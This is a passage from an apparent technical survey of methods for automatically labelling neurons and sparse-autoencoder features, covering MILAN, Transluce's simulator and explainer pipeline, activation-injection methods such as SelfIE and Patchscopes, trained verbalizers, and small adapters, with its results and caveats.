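Hernandez and colleagues treated agreement with people as a sanity check and argued that labels should be judged by what users can do with them. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on images, half of which had the correct class name written in the corner, then tested it on images with random class names. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Removing 13 of these neurons raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points,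 while a similar procedure that ignored the labels gained less than one point. They used the misleading test images to choose how many neurons to remove. When they chose the number without those images, the gain was 3.1 points.

A later independent test was much less favourable to MILAN. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) objected in *CoSy* that agreement with human captions only shows whether a label fits the images that activate a neuron most, and these may not represent its overall behaviour. They had a text-to-image model generate pictures from each label and measured how often a generated picture activated the neuron more than an ordinary photograph did. Guessing would give 0.5. On 50 neurons from each of six networks, MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, while CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which choose labels from lists of concepts, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96.

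The test is somewhat unfair to MILAN, which produced labels such as "white areas" and "nothing" that are hard to draw. It also favors INVERT, which selects labels using the same measure. But CLIP-Dissect had no such advantage and still did far better than MILAN. MILAN had learned to write what people would write about 15 images, which was often a poor guide to what else would activate the neuron.

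Retraining on the same descriptions brought little improvement. *DeViL* (2023), a later captioning system, reached an average BERTScore of 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN. Some of the strongest recent methods for image networks do not train a labeller. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses an off-the-shelf language model to propose a concept, then generates pictures of it and measures the neuron's response. It usually repeats this for ten rounds. On *CoSy*'s test, LINE scored 0.97 for one ResNet50, compared with 0.88 for the best earlier method. The test suits LINE because both judge labels by the neuron's response to generated pictures.

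### Transluce: learning from the best of many candidates

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, set out to label all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Human descriptions were no longer practical as the main source of labels, because an expert in the study spent about 3.6 minutes per neuron, which would come to some 27,500 hours for the whole model. Instead, the Transluce team, which included Schwettmann from the MILAN project, had a language model write many candidate labels for a neuron, chose the best using an automatic score, and used the chosen labels as training data.

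The researchers ran a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text through the target model to find examples. Neurons in this model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, so they gave each neuron two labels, one for each sign. For example, one neuron is strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative on text about the Pacific Northwest.

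The candidates came from GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. Its prompt contained one worked example and 10 to 20 activating texts, with the most active tokens in double curly brackets. Choi and colleagues varied the example and the texts between attempts so that the candidates would differ. Asking the model to reason first lowered the scores, perhaps because it made the candidates more alike.

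GPT-4o-mini's five candidate labels for one neuron in the last layer varied widely in score. Two vague labels about technical terms scored 0.04 and 0.01, one about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and one about the capital letters "A" and "B" scored 0.28. The best label, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. GPT-4o-mini found the right pattern, but a user who took a single answer would probably have missed it.

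### Training the simulator

Choi and colleagues ranked the candidate labels by simulation score. OpenAI had prompted a large model to predict the activations, but this was too slow for dozens of candidates per neuron, so the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a simulator. It takes a label and a text, and is trained to predict the neuron's real activation on each token, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10.

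Ideally, the labels in the training data would be accurate, but finding accurate labels was the purpose of the simulator. The team got around this in two stages:

1. They took about 2,100 neurons, paired their texts with randomly chosen candidate labels, good or bad, and trained a first simulator on roughly 100,000 such pairs.
2. They used the first simulator to find the best candidate for each of 2,000 other neurons, then trained a second simulator on those labels.

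The second simulator selected the labels from then on. It tested each candidate label on 25 texts that had not been used to write it. Twenty were among the texts that activated the neuron most, and five were random. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found that correlation on this kind of mix often fails to penalise a label that is too broad.

Choi and colleagues warn that training a simulator may teach it links between wording and activations that a human reader would not see, and so lead it to reward labels that are less useful to people.

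### Training the explainer

The 8-billion-parameter explainer was the last in a chain of three models. Choi and colleagues first had the prompted GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate labels for each direction of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce the winning labels. The fine-tuned version wrote 25 candidates for each direction of every neuron in the target model, and the winners went into a public database. Finally, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the database's labels for 8,000 neurons.

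Fine-tuning gave the model much of the benefit of the search. The prompted GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 candidates to match the score that the fine-tuned version reached with 50. The Llama explainer scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. A small open model thus outscored the commercial model used to train it, even though OpenAI's earlier work had found that explanations improved with the explainer's capabilities. However, GPT-4o-mini was the only prompted model in this comparison, so the result does not show that the explainer would beat a much stronger model with the same prompt.

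The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Three quarters of this paid for writing the candidates and the rest for scoring them. Its labels come from the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini rather than the Llama explainer because the team could run GPT-4o-mini faster.

### The comparison with a human expert

The comparison with people also used the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. Four experts labelled some trial neurons, and the one with the highest scores, a member of the team, then labelled 100. On texts that were not used to choose the labels, the automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. The automatic label was better for 75 of the 100 neurons.

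The simulator had learned from machine-written labels and might have favoured their style, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the simulator. The automatic labels still scored higher overall, 0.38 to 0.34, and did better on 65 neurons.

This is good evidence that the full procedure can match an expert on the simulation score. It is weaker evidence of the labeller's own skill, because the procedure chose from 25 candidate labels per neuron. The expert could also see the scores and revise, but wrote about three labels per neuron.

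### What later work changed

One problem was the choice of neurons as the unit to label. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) criticise giving a polysemantic neuron a single description, and point out that picking the best of several candidates gives the explainer no feedback for improving them. Their system splits a neuron's behaviour into separate concepts, four to six on average in Llama-3.1-8B, then revises each description according to its score. These revisions raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10.

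Researchers still use Transluce's labels. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses them to classify the neurons that are active when the model answers ethical questions, without checking the individual labels on those questions.

MILAN and the Transluce explainer both need activating examples for every neuron they label. Training made good labels easier to write but didn't reduce the work of finding the examples. Each new target model requires another pass over the whole collection of images or text. But because both labellers work from examples, neither depends on the target's internal vectors. Choi and colleagues note that their method would also work for SAE features, as long as someone supplies the activating texts.

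*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which involved members of both earlier teams, gave the labeller the feature's vector instead of examples. It trained the simulator with Transluce's recipe, but on Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. Producing the teacher labels and testing the results still required examples, but the trained model could label a new feature without them.

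## How is a language model trained to label a feature from its vector?

A feature's vector has as many numbers as the vectors the target model uses to represent tokens, so it can take a token's place in a prompt. In a step called injection, researchers write a prompt with a placeholder, such as the letter X, and put the feature's vector in that position while the model runs. The model then continues the prompt as if the feature were one of its words. Injection works to some extent in models with no special training.

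### Injection without training

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, started from the observation that a chatbot can summarise a message in its prompt, and replaced the message with an activation. They ran Llama-2-70B-Chat on an ordinary text and saved the activation of one token $i$ at one layer $\ell$. Then they gave the same model a second prompt, in which the user's message was only a placeholder and the reply began "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". While the model processed this prompt, they overwrote the activation at the placeholder:

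$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{s}^{(k)} \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_{i}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $s$ is the placeholder's position and $k$ is the layer where the replacement happens. In the experiments, $k$ was 3 and the placeholder appeared five times. The remaining layers ran as usual, and the model wrote its summary one token at a time.

The saved activation can come from a much later layer than the one it enters. Chen and colleagues suggest that this works because all layers read from and add to the same residual stream, so they may represent concepts similarly. In a test on synthetic text-adventure stories, the model had to choose between two possible states of an object, given only an activation from the object's last mention. Its accuracy was 60% to 80%, depending on the layer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, needed about 100 labelled examples to do as well.

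In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) describe a general version of the method. The researcher chooses the second prompt, the position and layer of the replacement, the model that writes the answer, and a function that can change the vector before it is inserted. In one such set-up, they took the vector for the last token of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers of a model. The model described Great Britain when given vectors from early layers, then the Great Depression, and then Alexander when given vectors from later layers. The token was "Great" throughout, so the answers must have depended on what the model had computed by each layer.

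However, the model can add information that isn't in the vector, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. If a vector stands only for Mount Everest, the model may write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, a fact it learned in training. To separate the two sources, *SelfIE* takes the probability of each word in the answer with the vector in place and subtracts its probability without the vector, keeping the preceding words the same. If "Everest" has a probability of 0.60 with the vector and 0.01 without it, the difference of 0.59 means that the word came from the vector. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.70 with the vector and 0.69 without it, the word follows from the rest of the sentence.

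### Treating a feature as an unknown word

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied the method to decoder directions. They prompted Gemma 2B with the question "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" and the start of an answer. At layer 2, they replaced the activation at X with the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by a chosen scale. This requires neither texts that activate the feature nor a larger model.

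One experiment tested half of the features in a layer-6 dictionary. For each feature, 32 explanations were generated at scales from 0 to 200, and cases where the vector seemed to have little effect were dropped. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then judged whether the explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's label. Agreement was about 51%, or 54% when only three explanations, selected by an automatic measure, were used.

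They then checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. By a lenient standard, the injected explanation alone was right for 33 features and Neuronpedia's label alone for 9. By a stricter standard, the numbers were 20 and 21. Neuronpedia's labels for these features came from GPT-3.5, which had seen only a few examples of each, so injection matched a weak version of example-based labelling. Injection also had many attempts per feature.

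The two standards differ because the prompt elicits a meaning, while many features respond to a particular word. One feature was strongly active only on "compile" and weakly active on some synonyms. Neuronpedia's label named the word, but the injected explanations described its meaning. Another feature was active on words that start with "Char". One of its explanations was "a give or gift", presumably by way of "charity", and a reader could not infer the spelling from it. A second prompt, an instruction to repeat X four times, recovered some of these words.

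### Why the strength of the vector matters

Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the scale strongly affected the answers and that the best scale varied between features. A scale that was too low produced a range of contradictory explanations, and one that was too high produced generic ones, along the lines of "a word or phrase that refers to something specific." Both kinds of answer read like fluent dictionary entries, because the prompt is worded to elicit a definition and the model writes one whether or not it has extracted any information from the vector.

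Llama, Gemma and most other current models rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer processes it, so the direction of the total in the residual stream matters, not its length. Suppose the placeholder's activation has length 50 and the feature's vector is at right angles to it. Adding the vector at length 1 turns the total by about 1 degree, which may have little effect on later layers. At length 10 the total turns by 11 degrees, and at length 50 by 45 degrees. At length 1,000 it turns by 87 degrees, and almost nothing is left of the activation the model would normally have at that position. The vector's length still matters if it replaces the activation instead of being added to it, because later layers add their own output at the same position, and a short vector soon makes up only a small part of the total.

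The decoder direction doesn't determine the right length, or scale, for the vector, since a feature's strength varies from text to text. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the model was using the vector. One was the cosine similarity between the feature's vector and the activation of the prompt's last token at layer 16. It rises as the vector begins to affect the model, but keeps rising after the answers have become generic. Another was the entropy of the answer's first word, which is low when the model gives one word most of the probability. Entropy goes up again at high scales, so a weighted difference of the two measures picked good scales more often than either one alone. But for some features, entropy was lowest at a scale of zero, where the model receives no feature at all, so low entropy is not evidence that the label comes from the vector.

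Trained labellers often use a formula that sets the length automatically. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about injected activations. After the second layer, they add the vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the placeholder's activation $\mathbf{h}$ as follows:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

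The double bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing by $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert$ removes the vector's own length, and multiplying by $\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert$ makes it as long as the activation it is added to, which is called norm-matched addition. In the example above, any vector would be scaled to length 50. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for SAE features. It also begins by training on Neuronpedia's labels, followed by a second stage that uses feedback from the target model.

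Karvonen and colleagues at first replaced the activation instead of adding to it. During training, the activations at the placeholder before the point of injection then grew by a factor of 20 at the first layer and 100,000 at the second. Switching to norm-matched addition solved this. They also found that injecting after the first layer instead of the second gave results that were 1% to 11% worse for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but the same training loss for two smaller models.

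Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that on Qwen3-8B, every run that replaced the token's embedding (its vector before the first layer) did much worse than norm-matched addition after the second layer, although they did not run a controlled comparison. They suggest that activations before the first layer point in very different directions from later ones, so a vector from the middle of the model doesn't fit there. Doubling the strength of the added vector improved their overall results only slightly, but raised the score for avoiding made-up details from 79% to 85%. A stronger vector may help the model base its whole answer on a single token, which language models rarely need to do.

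These experiments injected activations from running text, not SAE features. For SAE features, replacement at the embedding layer can work well if the model is trained with it.

### Fine-tuning Llama on the labels of its own features

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a paper from Transluce and MIT, contains one of the fullest tests of supervised training on features. It fine-tunes a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to label the features of the original model, which stays unchanged. The training data are decoder directions from Llama Scope, each paired with its Neuronpedia label. They cover 31 of the model's 32 layers, because one layer had no labels.

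The decoder direction takes the place of a token at the embedding layer, between two marker tokens that show where it starts and ends. The text around it comes from one of six templates, such as a question about what the vector means at a given layer. The labeller then has to produce the existing label. For a label $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{v},\,\ell}\Big[\sum_t \log p\,(y_t \mid y_{<t},\ \mathbf{v},\ \ell)\Big]$$

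where $\mathbf{v}$ is the decoder direction, $\ell$ is its layer, $y_{<t}$ stands for the label's earlier tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training features. This is the next-token loss, applied only to the words of the label.

Suppose a feature's label is "city names". Early in training, the labeller might give "city" a probability of 0.2 and then "names" a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30. If training raises these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.33. The templates are much the same for every feature, so the labeller has to use the vector to raise the probability of "city" for this feature without raising it for all the others.

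The layer number in the prompt mattered little. When the researchers left it out or gave a wrong one, about three quarters of the tokens in the labels stayed the same. Early attempts to train on features from outside the residual stream went badly. The researchers suspect that a vector has to enter the model at the same kind of place it came from, and the embedding layer, where the vectors enter, is the start of the residual stream.

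For testing, they held out 1,550 features, 50 from each layer:

| Method | Judge's rating | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained labeller | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Untrained injection, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 |

Both scores are multiplied by 100. Neuronpedia's own labels reached a simulation score of 43.3.

GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, compared each new label with the Neuronpedia label and rated the match from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A rating of 4 means that the labels are related and fairly similar, and the judge's instructions were to choose 5 when it was unsure between 4 and 5. The average rating is not the percentage of correct labels. An average of 76.2 out of 100 could mean that about three quarters of the labels matched perfectly and the rest not at all, or that nearly all of them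 were fairly similar.

To check the judge, one person looked at 100 pairs of predictions and decided which prediction in each pair was closer to its reference. The judge's ratings led to the same choice in 64 pairs and the opposite choice in 3. In the other 33, either the person or the ratings indicated a tie, but not both. The ratings are good enough to compare methods that differ by 18 points, but not methods that differ by a small amount.

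### What the nearest-neighbour comparison rules out

A labeller could score well on held-out features without learning to interpret vectors, by memorising the training labels and repeating the one for the most similar vector. This could work because large dictionaries contain many similar features, and neighbouring layers contain similar features too, so a held-out feature often has a near-duplicate in the training data.

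The nearest-neighbour baseline does this without a language model. For a new vector $\mathbf{v}$, it finds the training feature $\mathbf{v}_i$ with the largest dot product $\langle \mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v} \rangle$ and copies that feature's label. Its rating is 58.5, which is 17.7 points below the trained labeller's, and copying cannot explain that gap. Suppose the held-out feature stands for Italian cities and the nearest training feature stands for French cities. Copying yields "French cities", which is close enough for a middling rating. To write "Italian cities", the labeller has to combine what it has learned from several features, or use the processing that Llama's layers already apply to such a vector.

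The baseline copies from only one neighbour, so it doesn't show the best score a labeller could get from memory. A method that blended the labels of the ten nearest features might score higher, and the trained labeller could be doing something similar. But copying also scored 11.4 points lower than the trained labeller on the simulation score, which depends on the feature's real activations and not on whether the label sounds like Neuronpedia.

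Untrained injection scored lowest on the judge's rating but higher than copying on simulation. One likely reason is that copied labels have Neuronpedia's usual style and level of detail, which helps when a judge compares them with another Neuronpedia label. Untrained injection also had an advantage because the researchers generated an explanation at each of five scales and counted only the best.

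In a smaller experiment on Gemma 2 9B, the three methods ranked in the same order but with lower ratings. The trained labeller scored 43.5, copying 32.4 and untrained injection 24.1. The trained labeller's score rose to 57.1 when training started from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma. Training on a model's own features therefore helped in both model families, but other models cannot be expected to reach the Llama result.

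### Training only the layers after the injection

*SAEVerbalizer*, mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University, uses a different design for Google's Gemma 3 models. It injects each feature at the layer the feature came from, which for its best labeller is layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter model, about a quarter of the way through. It freezes every layer up to that point and trains only the later layers and the final step that turns activations into token scores.

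Training keeps the early layers frozen because an SAE's decoder directions describe the activations that those layers produce. If training changed the layers, the directions would no longer match the activations. The vector also enters after layer 16, so the earlier layers never process it and could not learn to interpret it.

The prompt announces that an intervention will take place inside the model and ends with "The target concept is:". There is no placeholder word. Instead, the vector goes into the last four tokens before the model's answer, which are part of the chat format, according to the formula

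$$\mathbf{h}'_s = \mathbf{h}_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_s$ is the activation of one of the four tokens, $\bar{n}$ is their average length and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$ this is almost the same as the formula in *Activation Oracles*. The default is 0.2, which turns an activation by about 11 degrees if the vector is at right angles to it.

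Training made the exact strength much less important. The researchers trained a separate labeller at each of six strengths. From $\alpha = 0.1$ to $\alpha = 1$, agreement with the reference labels stayed between 50.6% and 53.6% on the broadest test set. It dropped to 18.9% at $\alpha = 0.01$, where the activation turns by only half a degree. Changing the prompt wording or the choice of tokens made little difference. The researchers tested each labeller at the strength it had trained with, so these results do not show how well one labeller works on vectors of varying strength.

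### How the training labels were filtered

Before training, the researchers looked at 200 random features from layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter model. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most had no clear pattern in common. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. A labeller trained on all of Neuronpedia's labels would therefore mostly learn from noise.

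They therefore had a language model, Qwen3-30B, screen the labels in two stages:

1. The judge sees the label and up to 12 activating texts, with the most active token marked. It rates from 1 to 5 how consistent the marked tokens are and how specific the label is, then decides for each text whether the label fits. A feature passes with two ratings of at least 3 and a label that fits at least 75% of the texts.
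2. The judge repeats the assessment on the first eight texts, with stricter instructions. The feature now needs two ratings of at least 4, and the label must fit at least seven of the eight texts.

Features that pass both stages are good enough for training. A gold standard, used only for testing, requires two ratings of 5. The researchers read 50 of the surviving pairs and found that the labels generally fitted the texts.

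They built three test sets and kept all of them out of training. Two are random samples from the whole dictionary, one at the training standard and one at the gold standard. The third contains gold-standard features with low index numbers, from the start of the dictionary. This SAE's training gave priority to the earliest features, requiring them to reconstruct activations reasonably well without the rest. The table gives the share of labels that agreed with the reference, for a labeller trained on 48,000 features and for the same model without training:

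| Test set | Features | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training standard, whole dictionary | 1,000 | 52.3% | 1.6% |
| Gold standard, whole dictionary | 1,000 | 56.1% | 1.2% |
| Gold standard, start of dictionary | 200 | 80.5% | 2.5% |

The stricter standard added about 4 points, while moving to the start of the dictionary added 24. The 80.5% is therefore a poor guide to results on a typical feature, even one with an excellent reference label.

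The judge was also lenient, counting two labels as agreeing if one was broader than the other or if they were strongly and directly associated. "Animals" could therefore count as a match for a feature labelled "dogs". This makes the scores hard to compare with the ratings in the Llama experiment, where "mentions of dogs and cats" and "references to farm animals" were given as an example of a poor match.

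The untrained model is a weak baseline because it had only one attempt, at a fixed scale, with a prompt that doesn't present the feature as a word. Kharlapenko and colleagues got about 50% agreement from a much smaller untrained model by trying many scales. The large gap between the trained and untrained models therefore shows that this particular set-up needs training, not that an untrained model can do almost nothing. There is also no nearest-neighbour baseline, so we don't know how much of the 52.3% a labeller could achieve by copying the labels of similar training features. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

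### How much of the dictionary do the scores cover?

All three test sets contain only features that passed the filter. The researchers do not state what share of features passed, but the sizes of their data sets imply a minimum. At layer 16, at least 48,000 training features and 2,200 test features passed, a total of 50,200 out of about 262,000, or 19%. The true share could be higher, because 48,000 was the size of the largest training set they built.

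At layer 31 they had enough features to fill a training set of 12,000 but not the next size, 24,000. Between 14,200 and 26,200 features, including the test features, must therefore have passed, which is 5% to 10% of the dictionary. This is close to the 11.5% that they found by hand at the same layer.

The 52.3% agreement was measured on only a fifth of the dictionary, so the labeller matched the reference for roughly a tenth of all features. It may well be right about some of the others, but they have no trustworthy reference labels, and many may have no clear meaning. There is therefore no good reason to expect a label for a randomly chosen feature to be right half the time. The description of the Llama experiment mentions no such filter, so its scores cover a more typical set of features but depend on less reliable references.

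The share of labels that passes depends heavily on the filter and on where the labels came from. In a side experiment, Karvonen and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to generate new labels for 60,000 features of Qwen3-8B and kept the roughly three quarters that had a detection score above 80%. They used these labels to train an activation oracle to answer yes-or-no questions about features, and in a separate task trained it to list the texts that activate a feature most. The oracle became much better at describing features but did not surpass GPT-5 mini, which worked from examples. Generating the labels cost about $1,000 and the benefit for the team's main tasks was small, so they left features out of the final training data.

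### Combined and reversed vectors

A labeller that has learned to interpret directions should also respond sensibly to vectors that are not in any dictionary. *SAEVerbalizer* tests this in two ways and gives selected examples, but does not report how often the method failed.

In one experiment, researchers injected two features at once, each at half the usual strength. Features for exhaustion and deadlines gave "deadlines and exhaustion", river names and overflowing gave "river overflow", and love and coffee gave "love of coffee". Both vectors clearly influenced these labels, and no single stored label would account for them. But the researchers chose the pairs, and three of the seven they published involve the coffee feature, which combines easily with mornings, aromas and affection.

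In the other experiment, they reversed a feature's direction by making $\alpha$ negative. The labels changed but stayed on the same subject. Two features about lessons both became "lesson plan", and two about recent events both became "dates and years", although the vectors in each pair were far from parallel (cosine similarities of 0.09 and 0.18). The researchers take this as a sign that the labeller responds to a vector's direction rather than having stored a fixed label for each feature. The examples support that, but they can't show that the new labels are correct, because these SAEs never give a feature a negative strength and so a reversed direction has no activating texts to check its label against.

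The trained labeller also described some features that a prompt about a word's meaning fails to explain. For one that was active on words such as "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume", it wrote "gu- prefix". The "Char" feature, which Gemma 2B had explained as a gift without training as a labeller, has the same kind of spelling pattern. This example was also selected, but it shows that a labeller can sometimes recover spelling from a vector alone.

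## How few parameters and labels are enough?

Fine-tuning the labellers in the previous section could adjust most or all of a model's billions of parameters. Pepper and colleagues instead freeze Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and train only an adapter, a small map that changes a feature's vector before it enters the model. With their smallest useful adapter, which has 4,097 parameters, the frozen model labels features nearly as well as a fine-tuned model.

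### From one parameter to 16.8 million

As in untrained injection, the prompt asks for the meaning of a placeholder word. The feature's vector, rescaled to length 1 and passed through the adapter, replaces the placeholder's embedding. The reply starts with an opening quotation mark, and the training target is the feature's existing label followed by a closing quotation mark and an end-of-turn marker, so that the model learns to stop. Training backpropagates the error through all the frozen layers but updates only the adapter.

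Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the feature's vector, $d$ is its width (4,096 in this model) and $r$ is a chosen rank:

| Adapter | Formula | Parameters | At width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | $\mathbf{h}$ | 0 | 0 |
| Scale-only | $\alpha\mathbf{h}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Scalar affine | $\alpha\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$ | $d + 1$ | 4,097 |
| Low-rank only | $UV^\top\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$ | $2dr + d$ | 528,384 at rank 64 |
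| Scalar affine plus low-rank | $\alpha\mathbf{h} + UV^\top\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$ | $2dr + d + 1$ | 528,385 at rank 64 |
| Full-rank | $W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$ | $d^2 + d$ | 16,781,312 |

The number $\alpha$ sets the vector's length, and the bias vector $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every feature. For any two features, the scalar affine adapter gives

$$f(\mathbf{h}_1) - f(\mathbf{h}_2) = \alpha(\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_2)$$

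The bias cancels out, so the adapter moves all features together and cannot learn anything about a single feature. If it produces "Italian cities" for one vector and "French cities" for another, the frozen model must already be able to distinguish the two directions.

The low-rank term can treat some directions differently from others. $V^\top\mathbf{h}$ gives the dot products of the vector with $r$ learned directions, and $U$ turns these $r$ numbers back into a full-width vector. At rank 64, each matrix has 4,096 × 64 entries, so the two have 524,288 in total. The full-rank adapter has a separate weight for each pair of input and output numbers, or 4,096 × 4,096 weights.

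### What the extra parameters gain

Pepper and colleagues trained each adapter on layer-19 features from both sizes of Llama Scope dictionary. The table gives the validation loss (the loss on held-out features). The last column converts this loss into the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave each token of the label.

| Adapter | Validation loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
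| Untouched | 4.83 | 0.8% |
| Scale-only | 4.54 | 1.1% |
| Scalar affine | 1.79 | 17% |
| Scalar affine plus rank 4 | 1.69 | 18% |
| Scalar affine plus rank 64 | 1.62 | 20% |
| Scalar affine plus rank 256 | 1.62 | 20% |
| Rank 4 only | 2.00 | 14% |
| Rank 64 only | 1.65 | 19% |
| Full-rank | 1.74 | 17% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 4,097 parameters. Another half a million lower the loss by 0.17, and raising the rank from 64 to 256 gives no further improvement.

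Keeping the term $\alpha\mathbf{h}$ matters most at low ranks. An adapter with only a rank-4 term reduces each feature to four numbers. If two features differ only in directions that this term discards, the model receives the same vector for both and gives both the same label.

The full-rank adapter has a loss of 0.64 on its training features and 1.74 on held-out ones, so it has largely memorised the training labels. The scalar affine adapter shows almost no such gap. Even with early stopping, the full-rank adapter did worse than the best low-rank adapter. Its validation loss was lowest after one pass through the data, at about 1.70, when the best low-rank adapter had already reached 1.66.

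The useful number of parameters depends on the amount of training data. On a Gemma dictionary of 16,000 features, the scalar affine adapter did best, with a loss of 1.96, and adding a rank-64 term raised the loss to 2.08. On a Gemma dictionary of 131,000 features, the rank-64 term helped. With fewer labels, the extra parameters mostly make it easier for the adapter to memorise them.

A scalar affine adapter can also be too small. On topic vectors from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, its recall@1 was only 8%, compared with 51% after adding a rank-64 term and 53% for a full-rank adapter. The gap was much smaller on Llama, where scalar affine reached 79% and full-rank 94%. All of these figures count the best of six attempts. An adapter with 4,097 parameters worked on Llama's features, but that result may not carry over to other models or other kinds of vector.

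### Why a full matrix memorises features but not topics

On Llama's topic vectors, the full-rank adapter had the lowest validation loss, 1.16, compared with 1.21 for rank 64 and 1.37 for scalar affine. Pepper and colleagues attribute the difference to how many directions the vectors occupy. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. About 200 directions account for more than 90% of the variation among topic vectors, whereas SAE features spread over nearly all 4,096.

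A matrix can map perpendicular vectors to any outputs, independently of one another. In two dimensions, the first column of $W$ determines where (1, 0) goes and the second column determines where (0, 1) goes. Training can therefore fit one vector's label without affecting the other's, and without learning a rule that would help with new vectors. Real dictionaries have more features than dimensions, so a matrix can't map all of them independently, but it still has a lot of this freedom when the features spread over thousands of directions.

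A full matrix has about 370 parameters for each of the 45,418 features in Goodfire's 8B dictionary. But if topic vectors vary in only 200 directions, the matrix has about 200 × 4,096 = 819,200 usable parameters, or about 17 for each of the nearly 50,000 topics.

Pepper and colleagues ruled out another possible explanation, that the topics were harder to memorise because each had about 17 different descriptions in the training data, while each feature had one label. When they trained a full-rank adapter on topics with only the article title as a label, the validation loss kept falling to the end of training. When they gave each Goodfire feature five paraphrases in addition to its label, the validation loss reached its minimum about a third of the way through the first pass and then rose.

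None of these controls varied dimensionality, so they don't establish that it is the cause. Topic labels are also much more accurate than feature labels, because a language model wrote them from the topic's name and a filter removed inconsistent ones. Many feature labels are wrong, and an adapter can fit a wrong label only by memorising it. Training on topics with some labels swapped would show how much of the overfitting comes from wrong labels.

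### Does the bias vector do 85% of the work?

Pepper and colleagues report that the bias vector alone accounts for about 85% of the improvement. Adding it to the scale-only adapter lowers the loss from 4.54 to 1.79, a drop of 2.76 before rounding. The best adapter lowers the loss by 3.22 in total compared with the untouched vector. The same calculation gives 96% and nearly 100% on the two Gemma dictionaries.

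The 85% refers to loss, not to how much of a label's information the bias supplies. A labeller that received only the bias would write the same label for every feature, but it could still have a fairly low loss, because matching the usual style of the labels also lowers the loss. An untrained model answers the prompt with dictionary definitions, such as "a small hill or mound of earth", which look nothing like the training labels. Learning to begin with "references to", or to close the quotation mark after a few words, makes the training labels more probable for every feature.

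The rank-4 adapter without the $\alpha\mathbf{h}$ term passes on only four numbers about each feature, yet it achieves 88% of the best adapter's improvement in loss. Four numbers may be enough to separate program code from conversation, but probably not to identify thousands of different concepts. This suggests that most of the improvement requires very little information about the feature. An adapter with a bias and no vector would show how much of the improvement requires no information about the feature at all, but the published comparison does not include one.

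Lower loss doesn't reliably mean better labels either. On the larger Gemma dictionary, the order of the adapters by hit rate is exactly the reverse of their order by loss:

| Adapter (Gemma 2 9B) | Validation loss | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar affine plus rank 64 | 1.88 | 32.8% |
| Full-rank | 1.99 | 37.0% |
| Scalar affine | 2.01 | 38.9% |

Similarly, Bauer and colleagues found that the loss of activation oracles fell very predictably as training continued on one kind of training task, but they warn that the model may only have been learning surface statistics of the text.

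### Separating style from meaning

Pepper and colleagues tested what the bias contributes by giving trained adapters a vector of zeros, so that only the bias entered the model. An adapter trained on Llama Scope labels produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics". One trained on Goodfire's chat-heavy labels produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", and one trained on Wikipedia topics described the composer of *Eugene Onegin*. Each output is typical of the adapter's training labels. If a labeller gives a real feature the same label as the zero vector, the label probably doesn't come from the feature.

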